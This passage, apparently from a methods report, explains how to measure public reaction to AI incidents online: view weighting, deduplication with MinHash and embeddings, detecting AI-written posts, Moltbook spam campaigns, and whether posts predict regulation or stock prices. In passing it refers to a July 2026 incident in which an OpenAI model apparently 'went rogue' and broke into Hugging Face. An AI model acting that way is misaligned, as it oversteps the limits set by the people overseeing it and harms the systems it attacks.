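Views also reflect the platform's ranking algorithm, which chooses the posts that appear in each user's feed. As Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, explain, X's algorithm predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways and adds up the predictions. In the version that X published in 2023, the main terms were:

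score = 13.5 × chance of a reply + 1.0 × chance of a repost + 0.5 × chance of a like

Suppose the algorithm predicts a 10% chance that a user will like a joke about the incident, a 2% chance of a repost and a 0.5% chance of a reply. The joke scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.0675 = 0.1375. An argumentative post with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance each of a repost and a reply scores 0.165, so it ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the joke would score 0.095 and the argumentative post 0.08, so the joke would rank higher. Argumentative posts could therefore have lost views between July and September even if users were just as interested in them.

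The same formula makes it hard to separate engagement from reach. A post that the algorithm predicts people will like gets more views, and the extra views bring it more likes. Li and Gao also found that, among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of reactions to those linking to low-credibility sources and 46% of reactions to those linking to high-credibility ones. Counting every reaction equally would therefore give two such tweets the same score, while X's formula would probably score them differently.

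Nobody outside X can calculate a post's reach from the published code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the finished feed back through the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had released by 2025. They found 13 places where the running code depends on a model, list, service or setting that X hasn't published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, by default the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override this value. The weights from August 2026 reveal more, but an outsider would still need the predictions for every user.

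Audits can compare what different feeds show instead. Morosini and colleagues had each of their accounts alternate between X's algorithmic feed, called For You, and its chronological Following feed during November 2024. They calculated amplification as follows:

amplification = (share of For You posts / share of Following posts − 1) × 100%

If posts about an AI incident made up 3% of the For You feed and 2% of the Following feed, the amplification would be 50%. Morosini and colleagues found that For You amplified political, polarising, toxic and right-leaning posts. Unlike Following, For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figure reflects the different pools of posts as well as the ranking.

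Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, reached a similar result with real people. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned X users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. In the feeds that some participants recorded, the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. If X still did this in July 2026, the rogue AI frame, which most national media had adopted, may have had a smaller share of views on X than of posts. This is a guess, because neither audit looked at posts about AI incidents, and X has since changed its algorithm.

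Ibrahim and Girmay's study shows how repeated measurements can exaggerate such effects. They recorded each video's public metrics every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings. When they treated every reading as independent, the apparent difference in reach between political sides was so large that chance would produce it less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ tries. The difference disappeared when they used one value per account. Hourly readings of one video are nearly identical, so they inflate the sample just as an author does by repeating one opinion a hundred times.

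Other researchers try to adjust for the size of an author's audience. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) divides a post's views by its author's follower count, so 5,000 views count for more if the author has 1,000 followers than if the author has 100,000. The ratio helps show which posts did unusually well, but a high ratio could come from the algorithm or from reposts by enthusiastic followers.

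Without view counts, researchers have to model exposure. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) assumes that each user sees a fixed number of posts per period, plus a set number for each retweet they made in the previous period. If the fixed number were 50 and each retweet added 20, someone who had made ten retweets would see 250 posts and someone who had made none would see 50. This is probably the weakest assumption for studying public reaction, because it gives everyone who didn't retweet the same exposure, whether they spend five minutes a day on the site or five hours.

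### The case for and against weighting

The case for weighting is that most posts have almost no audience. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, the median tweet had seven views after about half an hour, while about 0.5% of tweets had more than 1,000. A plain count gives them all equal weight. Engagement counts also include people who never write anything. The 199 newspaper comments had 4,372 upvotes, and although one reader can upvote many comments, the upvotes probably represent far more people than the comments do.

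The argument against weighting posts by engagement is that the result looks like a measure of opinion but partly reflects the platform's choices about what to show people. A post can also have many views because people are mocking it. And a researcher who tries likes, reposts and views before deciding which to publish can arrive at a preferred answer just as easily as by choosing among prompts for a classifier.

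Weighting can also make a large sample very imprecise. Suppose 8,000 posts have 4 million views, and one of them has 1 million while the others have about 375 each. The effective sample size is the square of the total views divided by the sum of the squared views of each post:

effective sample size = 4,000,000² / (1,000,000² + 7,999 × 375²) ≈ 16

The weighted share is then about as precise as a share based on 16 equally viewed posts. It also depends heavily on the label of the most viewed post. If posts alleging a stunt have 20% of the views and a classifier wrongly adds the most viewed post to them, the figure rises to 45%. People should therefore check the labels of the most viewed posts by hand, even when software labels the rest.

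Whether to weight posts depends on what is being measured. Weighting by views suits the press officer's question about what people were likely to come across, but not a study of which explanations people wrote down. Weighting by likes is hardest to justify as an estimate of exposure, though it can be useful as a rough measure of approval.

### Reporting results when counts are missing

Posts without counts usually differ from the rest. X shows no views for older posts or for posts in its communities, and YouTube shows none for individual image posts in its feed of short videos. Some YouTube channel owners hide likes or disable comments, and those who expect a hostile reaction have more reason to do so. The largest gap is between platforms. Bluesky shows no view counts, so a study of the July incident that weighted posts by views would have to drop everything posted there, including the replies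 to Platformer's columnist that dismissed the danger.

A missing count is not the same as a zero. Miwa and Sasahara set hidden likes and disabled comments to zero in their main analysis, then repeated it without those videos. Ishimaru's shortfall in engagement was slightly larger without them, so the choice didn't affect their conclusion. But only about 3% of the videos had hidden likes, and about 3% had disabled comments. The choice would matter much more in a sample with many missing counts.

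The invented sample of 10,000 posts had no view counts. Suppose the researcher now obtains them for 8,000 of the posts, which have 4 million views in total. Of these 8,000, 2,000 allege a stunt, and those have 800,000 views. The remaining 2,000 posts in the sample are from a platform that doesn't show views, and 1,000 of them allege a stunt.

| Measure | Share alleging a stunt |
|---|---|
| All posts, unweighted | 30% |
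| Posts with a view count, unweighted | 25% |
| Views of posts with a count | 20% |
| Views of all posts, if the uncounted ones average at most 500 | 16% to 36% |
| Views of all posts, if the uncounted ones average at most 2,000 | 10% to 60% |

The second row separates two effects. Dropping the posts without counts lowers the share from 30% to 25%, and weighting the remaining posts lowers it to 20%. If the researcher reported only the first and third rows, readers would think weighting had caused the whole fall.

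The last two rows give lower and upper bounds on stunt posts' share of views. Both assume that the 2,000 uncounted posts average 500 views, which adds 1 million views to the total. If none of these views went to stunt posts, their share is 800,000 / 5,000,000, or 16%. If all of them did, it is 1,800,000 / 5,000,000, or 36%. The researcher therefore can't say whether stunt posts had a larger or smaller share of views than of posts. The limit of 500 is the average for the counted posts, and it may not hold on another platform. With a limit of 2,000, stunt posts could have most of the views. With no limit, the bounds would run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

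Researchers should report the weighted and unweighted shares together, along with the date the views were counted and the number of posts with no view count. They shouldn't claim that "the public saw" anything. For the invented sample, an accurate sentence would be: "Posts alleging a stunt received 20% of recorded views, measured a week after posting, but a fifth of the posts had no view count."

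## Which duplicate and automated posts should count?

A message often spreads because others copy it, and each copy can enter the sample as a separate post. Many researchers delete duplicates before counting. This helps answer some questions but distorts the answers to others, because people and programs repeat text for different reasons.

### Kinds of repetition

| Kind | How it arises | When to remove the copies |
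|---|---|---|
| Collection error | The researcher's program saves one post twice | Always |
| Repost | A user passes on someone else's post | When counting arguments, but not when measuring spread |
| Shared headline | A user shares a news link and the site fills in the headline | When studying people's own words, but not when studying which news they pass on |
| Cross-post | One author posts the same text in several places | When counting authors or arguments, but not when adding up views |
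| Copied slogan | Many people paste the same sentence | When counting arguments, but not when counting supporters |
| Coordinated campaign | A few operators post through many accounts | When counting people or arguments, but not when measuring what users came across |
| Machine-written variations | An operator has a language model rewrite one message many times | As for a coordinated campaign, if the researcher can find them |

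Collection errors are the easiest to fix. In an earlier invented example, 6,000 posts contained "OpenAI", 6,000 contained "Hugging Face" and 2,000 contained both. A researcher who searched for each name separately and merged the results would have 12,000 rows but only 10,000 posts. Platforms give each post an ID number, so keeping one row per ID removes the duplicates. Deleting rows with repeated text would also remove distinct posts, since two strangers can both write "lol, sure".

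Slogans are harder to count because identical posts can come from many people or from one. If 400 people post a sentence that an advocacy group suggested in favour of the shutdown bill, the sample contains one argument and 400 supporters. If one person posts it from 400 accounts, there is only one supporter. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs other evidence, such as when the accounts were created and when they posted.

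Giving each set of copies a group number is usually better than deleting anything. The researcher can then count posts, authors or groups, and readers can see how much the choice matters.

### One headline, 600 times

Suppose that 600 of the 1,500 invented posts containing both "rogue" and "OpenAI" are copies of one headline. The lift between the two words was 1.25, meaning that they shared 25% more posts than chance would produce. Keeping a single copy of the headline removes 599 posts. That leaves 9,401, of which 1,401 contain "rogue", 5,401 contain "OpenAI" and 901 contain both:

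lift = 901 / (1,401 × 5,401 / 9,401) = 901 / 805 = 1.12

About half of the association came from one newsroom's wording. The better figure for studying how people themselves connect the two words is 1.12.

Removing the copies also changes other results. If none of the headline posts alleges a stunt, the stunt frame's share rises from 30% to 3,000 / 9,401, or 31.9%, although nobody has become more suspicious. If 600 different people shared the headline, removing the copies could also drop 599 of them from a count of authors. A researcher who wants to know how many people passed on the rogue AI frame should keep all 600 posts.

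### How software finds near-duplicates

Copies often differ slightly, so software has to measure how similar two posts are. It first normalises the text, usually by changing capitals to lower case and removing links, punctuation and user names. Removing emoji is risky, because an eye-rolling face may be the only sign that someone is mocking a headline.

The software then splits each post into overlapping pieces of three words. "OpenAI model goes rogue" has two: "openai model goes" and "model goes rogue". The Jaccard similarity of two posts is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in either:

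similarity = shared pieces / all pieces

The invented sample has about 50 million pairs of posts, which a computer making a million comparisons per second could check in under a minute. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of posts. Leskovec (2025) calculates in the Stanford course *Mining Massive Datasets* that a million documents would take about five days at that speed. The 5.7 million Reddit posts in Google's study of AI harms would take about six months.

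A method called MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. The software puts all the pieces in the sample into a random order and records which of each post's pieces comes first. The chance that two posts have the same first piece equals their Jaccard similarity, because each piece found in either post is equally likely to come first, and the posts' first pieces match only if both posts contain that piece. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each post a list of 100 first pieces, called its signature.

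The software next divides each signature into 20 bands of five results. It compares two posts in full only if all five results match in at least one band:

chance of a full comparison = 1 − (1 − similarity⁵)²⁰

If two posts are 80% alike, a given band matches with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. All 20 bands fail to match with probability 0.672²⁰, or 0.00035, so the software catches the pair with probability 0.9996. For a pair that is 40% alike, the probability is only 0.19. Comparing such a pair in full takes some extra time but does no harm, because it shows that the posts are not close enough.

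Using fewer bands causes fewer unnecessary comparisons but misses more copies. Ten bands of ten, for example, would catch only 68% of pairs that are 80% alike. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on the method, suggests setting the bands to also catch pairs that are less alike if missing a copy would be worse than spending time on extra comparisons.

These settings work better for web pages than for short posts. The table compares four invented posts with an invented headline, "OpenAI model goes rogue and hacks Hugging Face".

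| Post | Shared pieces | All pieces | Similarity | Chance of a full comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wow. OpenAI model goes rogue and hacks Hugging Face" | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | Over 99.9% |
| "Lol sure, OpenAI model goes rogue and hacks Hugging Face" | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| "OpenAI model goes rogue and attacks Hugging Face" | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 8% |
| "An AI built by OpenAI broke free and attacked Hugging Face" | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0% |

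The mocking post that begins "Lol sure" is much more similar to the headline than the sincere version with "attacks" is, because changing one word alters half of the headline's six pieces. If a word in the middle of a 50-word post changed, the two versions would still share 45 of 51 pieces, or 88%. Comparing single words instead would raise the "attacks" version's similarity to 7 of 9, or 78%, but would ignore word order. Whatever the method, someone should read a sample of the groups before merging them, looking especially for short comments added to copied text.

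### Rewritten copies

The last post in the table has the same message as the headline but shares no three-word piece with it. A language model can produce hundreds of such versions in minutes. *TeleTwin* (2026), which simulates crisis discussion on the messaging app Telegram, points out that most methods for detecting coordinated accounts rely on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or near-simultaneous posts. Operators with a language model can easily avoid these traces.

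Researchers can find some of these rewritten copies by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) explains that a paraphrase changes the words and sentence structure but keeps the meaning, and that embedding-based scores measure meaning better than word matching does.

In the best test of this approach, *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022), trained assistants found every reprinted article on the front pages of US newspapers from four days between 1930 and 1974. On average, true copies shared only 30% of their three-word sequences, because editors had shortened them and scanning had introduced errors. With 20 bands of five, this approach would fully compare a pair with 30% overlap less than 5% of the time.

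Silcock and colleagues trained an embedding model on known copies. It grouped the articles better than MinHash, scoring 91.5 against 73.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A standard embedding model without this training scored 70, slightly worse than MinHash, so anyone who uses one on posts about an incident should first check its groups by hand.

When the trained model merged articles wrongly, they typically shared a quotation, reported the same story separately, or included an update with newer facts. All three cases would be common in posts about the July break-in. Merging updates could combine a July post about one or two agents with an August post about 700 agents, and hide how the story changed.

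Separate posts with the same meaning are a bigger problem. If 300 people independently write that the break-in was a stunt, their posts will have similar embeddings, and software that keeps one post per group will reduce 300 opinions to one. Researchers can use similarity of meaning to choose which posts to examine, but not to tell copying from agreement. Posting times and account ages help somewhat, since 300 similar posts are more likely to be a campaign if they come within one minute from accounts created that morning than if they come over a week from old accounts. But breaking news also makes many people write similar things at once.

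### What copies do to topic models

Topic models work fairly well on collections that contain duplicates. In *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, Schofield, Thompson and Mimno (2017) removed duplicates from two collections of news articles, then added copies back in controlled amounts. They trained LDA, which treats each text as a mixture of topics, on these collections. When they repeated a single article in a set of 2,500, LDA described the other articles about as well as before until there were 4,096 copies, more than all the other articles combined. One topic could absorb the copies, leaving the other topics to describe the remaining articles. When they copied many different articles, the effect on the uncopied articles was negligible as long as they copied fewer than 10% of the articles.

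Schofield and colleagues recommend training a topic model with slightly more topics than needed and checking whether repeated text dominates several of them. If it dominates only one or two, the researcher can ignore those topics and leave the repeated text in the data.

This advice is less safe for posts about one incident. It works only if the repeated text uses different words from the rest, but a headline about the July break-in uses the same words as most other posts. The news articles were also much longer than posts, averaging about 200 words in one collection and 500 in the other.

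Automatic quality scores may not reveal that duplicate posts have distorted a topic model. A topic that mostly reproduces one repeated text can score as very coherent, because the words of a single text usually fit together. A researcher who picks the model with the highest coherence could therefore pick the one that copies have distorted most.

### Posts written by AI

Some automated posts aren't copies of anything. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) looked for AI-written text in 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They found little overall, though it reached 9% in some communities in some months. In r/politics, it never exceeded 1.3% of the comments they tested. A small fraction of users often produced much of the AI-written text.

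These estimates are deliberately low. La Cava and colleagues set a very strict threshold for calling a text AI-written, and they tested only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or parts of words). That left 9 million of 38 million comments and excluded the short replies where much of the arguing takes place, so the study can't show how many of those AI wrote. People may well have written some of the flagged comments, because La Cava and colleagues describe AI use in r/teenagers as consistently high throughout a period that began almost eleven months before ChatGPT's release.

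The share is probably higher now, but the best recent figure is for web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of the pages an automated crawler could collect in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It varied widely even among web pages, from about 12% on the sites with the best connections to other important sites to 27.5% on the least connected, so 24% is not a reliable estimate for posts on X or Reddit.

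Visokay and colleagues' method is easier to transfer than their result. They ran detectors on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, to estimate how often they wrongly flag human writing. They then used labelled texts to estimate how much AI writing the detectors miss, and corrected the totals for both errors, much as the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects estimates of stance. A researcher studying an incident could likewise test a detector on old posts from the same platform.

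Detectors of AI text can make large errors. One that Visokay and colleagues tested found only 15% of the AI text in languages other than English. *TeleTwin* describes text detectors as having limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages. It also cites an experiment in which bot detectors, which judge accounts rather than single texts, became less accurate on simulated accounts run by language models. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that text detectors don't work when someone has trained the model on real social media posts. Detectors are therefore more likely to catch people who paste in a chatbot's answer than a campaign that tries to avoid detection.

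Detectors also wrongly flag some groups' writing more often than others'. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an older detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts by users who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by others. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written, so these are not exact false alarm rates.

Even a false-positive rate this low matters when AI-written posts are rare. Suppose AI wrote 200 of the 10,000 invented posts, and a detector finds half of them and wrongly flags 1.5% of the human-written posts. It flags 100 AI-written posts and 147 human ones. Deleting every flagged post would remove more human posts than AI-written ones and leave 100 AI-written posts in the sample.

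Researchers may not need to delete AI-written posts, since someone who asks a chatbot to improve their English still holds the opinion in the post. When researchers are counting people, it matters more whether one operator runs many accounts than whether software chose the words. A study of the public's vocabulary has a better reason to exclude AI-written posts.

### Campaigns and impostors on Moltbook

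Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could pose as software there, the reverse of what researchers worry about on most platforms. Within days of the launch, the site's agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread around the world.

The number of accounts on Moltbook was a poor measure of how many people or AI agents were using it. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that the security firm Wiz had traced the site's 1.5 million claimed agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site could not check whether an agent was AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that he could register a million agents in minutes. An unprotected database also let outsiders post as any existing agent, according to 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database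 Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

The number of posts was just as easy to inflate. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) identified two spam campaigns on 31 January, both from the same two accounts and probably run by one operator. The campaigns produced 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in one minute. The larger campaign had 5,295 posts built around a slogan that included "No more humans".

That campaign shows how much the treatment of copies can affect a finding. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) classified only 646 of 137,485 Moltbook posts from 28 January to 5 February (0.5%) as anti-human. The slogan campaign alone had 5,295 posts, so either the paper's archive missed most of them or its keywords did not match the slogan. Adding all of the campaign's posts would raise the anti-human share to about 4%, while adding only one copy would leave it at 0.5%, which is the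 better estimate of how many agents expressed hostility. Either way, pro-human posts were more common, at roughly 10%.

Counting accounts instead of posts would not have removed every coordinated campaign. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, including similar names, duplicate posts and simultaneous activity, in 13.7% of agents. In the largest operation, 136 agent names posted the same text for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times.

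Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents acting on their own from those people were directing. Most agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, usually four hours or more. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of three, four and five hours give a ratio of about 0.2, which suggests an agent running on its schedule. Two gaps of half an hour and one of 11 hours give about 1.2, which suggests that a person stepped in.

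Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. After a 44-hour shutdown, operators had to reconnect their agents, and the accounts with irregular timing came back first, which gives the method some support. But a person's script that posts every hour would look autonomous, and an agent with an unreliable connection would look human-influenced. The percentages also leave out more than four fifths of the 55,932 agents in the data, presumably most of them because they posted too little.

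Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments. After the site intervened, this kind of bot farming fell from 32.1% to 0.5% of activity. On a chart of comments, the drop could have looked like a sudden loss of interest among the agents.

A filter can affect posts and comments very differently. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 47.9% of 2.8 million Moltbook comments as having little substance, compared with 4.7% of posts. This category includes spam and near-duplicates, but also greetings and replies that add nothing new.

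Paid campaigns are harder to document than coordinated ones, because a post usually contains no trace of payment. Moltbook offers something close to a documented paid campaign. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. Posts elsewhere from people alarmed by these screenshots were still real reactions, and a study of public discourse should keep them. Grouping them by what they responded to would be difficult, though, because text-matching software can't compare the words in a shared image without first extracting them.

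## Have such measures predicted government decisions or market moves?

Companies and officials who pay for a count of posts after an AI incident may want to know whether the anger will lead to an investigation, a new law or a fall in a share price. Even an accurate count may not predict these outcomes. In studies of elections, legislators and stock markets, changes in posts often coincide with other events, but there is little good evidence that posts forecast those events better than simpler information does.

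### What a forecast has to beat

A forecaster has to commit to a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. The prediction also has to be accurate on new data, because a formula adjusted to fit past cases will usually fit those cases well. It has to predict better than a simple baseline, such as one using the amount of news coverage or the outcome's own past values. A measure that doesn't improve on the baseline has no predictive validity, even if it closely follows the outcome.

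Suppose 10 of 50 invented AI incidents lead to an official investigation within 90 days. The Brier score grades forecasts by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the investigation happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives every incident a 20% chance, the rate among earlier incidents, scores:

(10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.2²) / 50 = 0.16

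Another forecaster counts news articles and gives the 10 most heavily covered incidents a 60% chance of leading to an investigation and the other 40 a 10% chance. If six of the heavily covered incidents and four of the others lead to investigations, this forecaster scores 0.12. Suppose a forecast based only on posts scores 0.13, and one based on both posts and news scores 0.12. The posts beat the flat 20% guess, so a company selling the forecast could truthfully say that posts predicted investigations. But a customer who already counts news articles would get no better a score by adding posts.

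Many studies use a test named after the economist Clive Granger. The researcher fits two formulas to the same series, such as the daily changes in a share price:

change today = constant + effects of past changes

change today = constant + effects of past changes + effects of past posts

If the second formula fits better by more than chance would explain, researchers say that posts "Granger-cause" the price changes. The name is misleading, because the test shows only that past values of one series help to forecast another. Researchers also normally compare the formulas on the same data they used to fit them, so a positive result doesn't show that a forecast would work on new data.

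News can make posts pass this test even if the posts have no influence. In a hypothetical 100-day period, major AI news breaks on 10 days. Posts surge on eight of those days and on two of the other 90. Regulators issue a statement the day after half of the news days with a surge and half of those without one, but never after a day without news. A statement then follows 4 of the 10 surges (40%) but only 1 of the 90 days without a surge (about 1%). Posts look like a strong predictor, although the chance of a statement after a news day is 50% with or without a surge.

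Researchers can deal with this by adding news coverage to both formulas, but the correction depends on how well they measure that coverage. If they miss a television report that prompted both the posts and the statement, they will still attribute the report's effect to the posts.

Posts may reveal an event early or move with an outcome without being able to forecast what regulators or investors will do next. For instance, users may complain about a fault before the company admits it, or people may write about a share price as it falls.

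### The lesson from elections

Elections are a good test of forecasts because they have a fixed date and an official result. In *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), Andranik Tumasjan and colleagues counted about 100,000 tweets that mentioned parties or politicians before Germany's federal election of September 2009. Each party's share of mentions differed from its share of the vote by 1.65 percentage points on average, which the researchers described as close to the accuracy of traditional polls. Using the 2005 result as the forecast would have been off by about 4 points.

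But the 2010 paper counted only the six parties already in parliament. Andreas Jungherr, Pascal Jürgens and Harald Schoen replied in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (2012) that the same method would have put the Pirate Party first if it had been included. This small party, which campaigned on internet freedom, had about 35% of the mentions but won 2% of the vote. The choice of parties may have seemed reasonable at the time, but nobody had committed to it in advance, because the 2010 paper came out after the election.

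If a few prolific authors wrote most of the posts that use the stunt frame, counting those posts could mislead a forecaster in the same way as counting mentions of the Pirate Party.

Later studies did not establish that Twitter could predict elections. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, complained that most researchers seemed more interested in claiming positive results than in using sound, reproducible methods, and that many recent papers cited only the studies that supported them. This matters because some forecasts will succeed by luck. If 32 teams tossed coins to predict the winners of five two-candidate elections, we would expect one team to get all five right. A reader who saw only that team's paper could easily conclude that its method worked.

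Gayo-Avello's *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012) found no strong evidence that Twitter could replace traditional polls, although it might give "a glimpse" of the outcome. The review also recommended comparing each forecast with an election baseline, according to *Predicting the 2020 US Presidential Election with Twitter* (2021). Most studies at that time counted tweets or scored them as positive or negative, so the review doesn't show how well a modern stance classifier would do. Even a better classifier wouldn't capture the opinions of people who don't post.

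### Do legislators follow the public?

Government decisions are harder to study than elections because they have no fixed date and come in many forms. The most detailed evidence is about an earlier stage, when legislators choose which subjects to talk about. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) collected 651,116 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2013 and 2014. They also collected tweets from about 25,000 random US users, 10,000 people who followed major news outlets, and 10,000 supporters of each party, identified by the members of Congress they followed.

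The researchers used LDA to find 100 topics in the legislators' tweets and kept 46 political issues. They calculated the share of its attention that each group gave to each issue every day. They then used a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each group's attention today depends on every group's attention over the previous seven days. This works like a Granger test in all directions at once. The equations also included tweets from 36 large media outlets to partly control for the effect of news.

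The table shows how much extra attention legislators were predicted to give an issue, in total over 15 days, after a group's attention to it rose by 10 percentage points for one day.

| Group whose attention rose | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic supporters | about 3 points | 2 points |
| Republican supporters | 2.5 points | about 3 points |
| People who follow major news outlets | 2.25 points | about 1.75 points |
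| Random US users | 2 points | 1.5 points |

The effects in the other direction were smaller. A similar rise in attention among members of Congress predicted a rise of only 0.75 to 1.25 points among Republican supporters. Barberá and colleagues concluded that legislators were more likely to follow the public than to lead it, and that they mainly followed their own supporters.

The gap between supporters and random users in the table is not very large, but random users paid so little attention to politics that a 10-point rise among them was unlikely. For a forecast about an AI bill, 10,000 posts from people who follow members of Congress could therefore be more useful than a much larger sample of posts from all users.

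Changes in media attention also predicted changes in what legislators and party supporters tweeted about, more strongly than the reverse, so news coverage is a demanding baseline for any forecast based on posts. Barberá and colleagues call their analysis descriptive rather than causal, because unmeasured events could have affected all the groups. They also measured what legislators tweeted about rather than what laws they passed, and a legislator can tweet about an issue often without supporting a bill on it.

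### What followed the July incident

At first glance, public reaction to the July 2026 break-in seems to have led to action. Two members of Congress introduced the shutdown bill that same month. OpenAI paused training after the incident, and by late September leaders of AI companies were among those calling for a slowdown.

Posts came before several of these steps, but so did the news coverage, and OpenAI knew details that nobody outside the company could have posted about. The members of Congress may have been working on their bill before the incident. Public opinion had also been souring for at least a year, so some demand for regulation would probably have existed anyway.

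A single sequence of events also can't show which measure of the posts would have been the right one to track. Both fearful posts and posts calling the affair a publicity stunt came before the pause, so a researcher looking back from September could choose whichever fitted the outcome. To test whether either measure has predictive validity, the researcher would need many incidents, including ones that drew a surge of posts but no official response.

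Existing collections of incidents could supply the cases, but they were built for other purposes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved disclosed, dates each incident from when the harm began, if the records report it. By that rule, the July incident would start several days before the public could have written about it. The study also treats later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. That makes sense for counting harms, but a forecaster needs separate dates for the incident and the official response.

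*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents using 9,705 news articles. It could help researchers define the outcomes they want to forecast, but it covers only responses that were publicly documented and visible in the media. If a regulator quietly fined a company, the fine would be missing from the data and would probably draw few posts. Testing on this data would exaggerate the connection between posts and official action, because both the posts and the recorded actions would depend on press coverage.

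Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used online attention to find some of the incidents in another collection, *RiskNet*. They started with hundreds of millions of news records and also searched about 340,000 trending topics from Chinese platforms such as Weibo and Douyin, looking for related news reports when a topic seemed to be about AI. This is a reasonable way to find incidents that other sources miss, but it means some incidents are in the data because people were discussing them. The collection may therefore lack the little-discussed incidents that a forecaster needs for comparison.

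### The Twitter mood study

Predictions about share prices are easier to test than predictions about laws because prices change every trading day. In the best-known study, *Twitter mood predicts the stock market*, Bollen, Mao and Zeng (2010) scored tweets from 2008 on six moods, such as calm and happy, and on a standard measure of positive and negative tone. They reported that adding certain moods significantly improved predictions of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies. Calmness worked best, and the model that used it was 86.7% accurate in predicting whether the index would rise or fall.

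Lachanski and Pav (2017) pointed out in *Shy of the Character Limit* that 86.7% accuracy meant 13 correct days out of 15, all in December 2008. Guessing by coin toss would be right on 13 or more of those days only 0.37% of the time, but that calculation assumes a single test chosen in advance, and Bollen and colleagues had tried several moods and combinations of moods.

Their Granger tests have the same weakness. They tested seven measures, each with one to seven days of past values, and counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. With 49 tests, we would expect about five significant results even if mood had no effect on prices, and they got seven. Five of these were for calmness, but the tests for two, three and four days of past values use largely the same data, so five in a row are weaker evidence than five separate findings.

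Another problem was that some of the mood scores used information from the future. Bollen and colleagues adjusted each day's score using the average of the days before and after it. A Monday's score could depend on tweets from the following Thursday, which no investor could have read on Monday. They wrote that they had not adjusted the scores this way for the 15-day test, but did not say whether they had for the Granger tests. The same mistake is easy to make when studying an AI incident. For example, a chart that shows each day's posts as a percentage of the monthly average can't be made until the month ends.

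Lachanski and Pav bought the relevant tweets from Twitter and reconstructed the study. They estimated that they had about 90% of the original data, because users had deleted the rest. One of their two measures of calmness was related to the index in the period Bollen and colleagues had chosen. When Lachanski and Pav added the earlier tweets the original study had left out, neither measure had a significant effect. They then tested several models on 40 trading days in November and December 2008 that they had not used to fit the models.

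| Model | Data used to fit it | Days correct without mood | Days correct with mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2007 to November 2008 | 24 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Non-linear | July 2007 to November 2008 | 27 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Linear | February to November 2008 | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Non-linear | February to November 2008 | 20 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Adding Twitter mood to the models changed the number of days they predicted correctly by between minus four and plus two, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. The most accurate model in the table didn't use mood. The linear model was right on 25 days (62.5%) with mood and 24 days with past prices alone, so reporting only the first result might have made mood seem useful.

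Lachanski and Pav didn't have the original mood-scoring program, so they couldn't repeat the study exactly. The hedge fund Derwent Capital Markets worked with Bollen and colleagues to trade on their finding, but shut down within a year and sold its assets for about £120,000. Funds can fail for many reasons, such as high costs, so this is only weak evidence against the method. But a fund that could predict the market's direction on 13 days out of 15 should have made an enormous profit.

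### Posts about individual companies

People who tweet about a company's shares are more likely to know something relevant than people who tweet about feeling calm. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (Ranco, Aleksovski and colleagues, 2015) covers 1.5 million tweets about the 30 Dow companies over 15 months. The researchers trained a sentiment classifier on more than 100,000 tweets labelled by financial experts. The classifier was right 76% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other.

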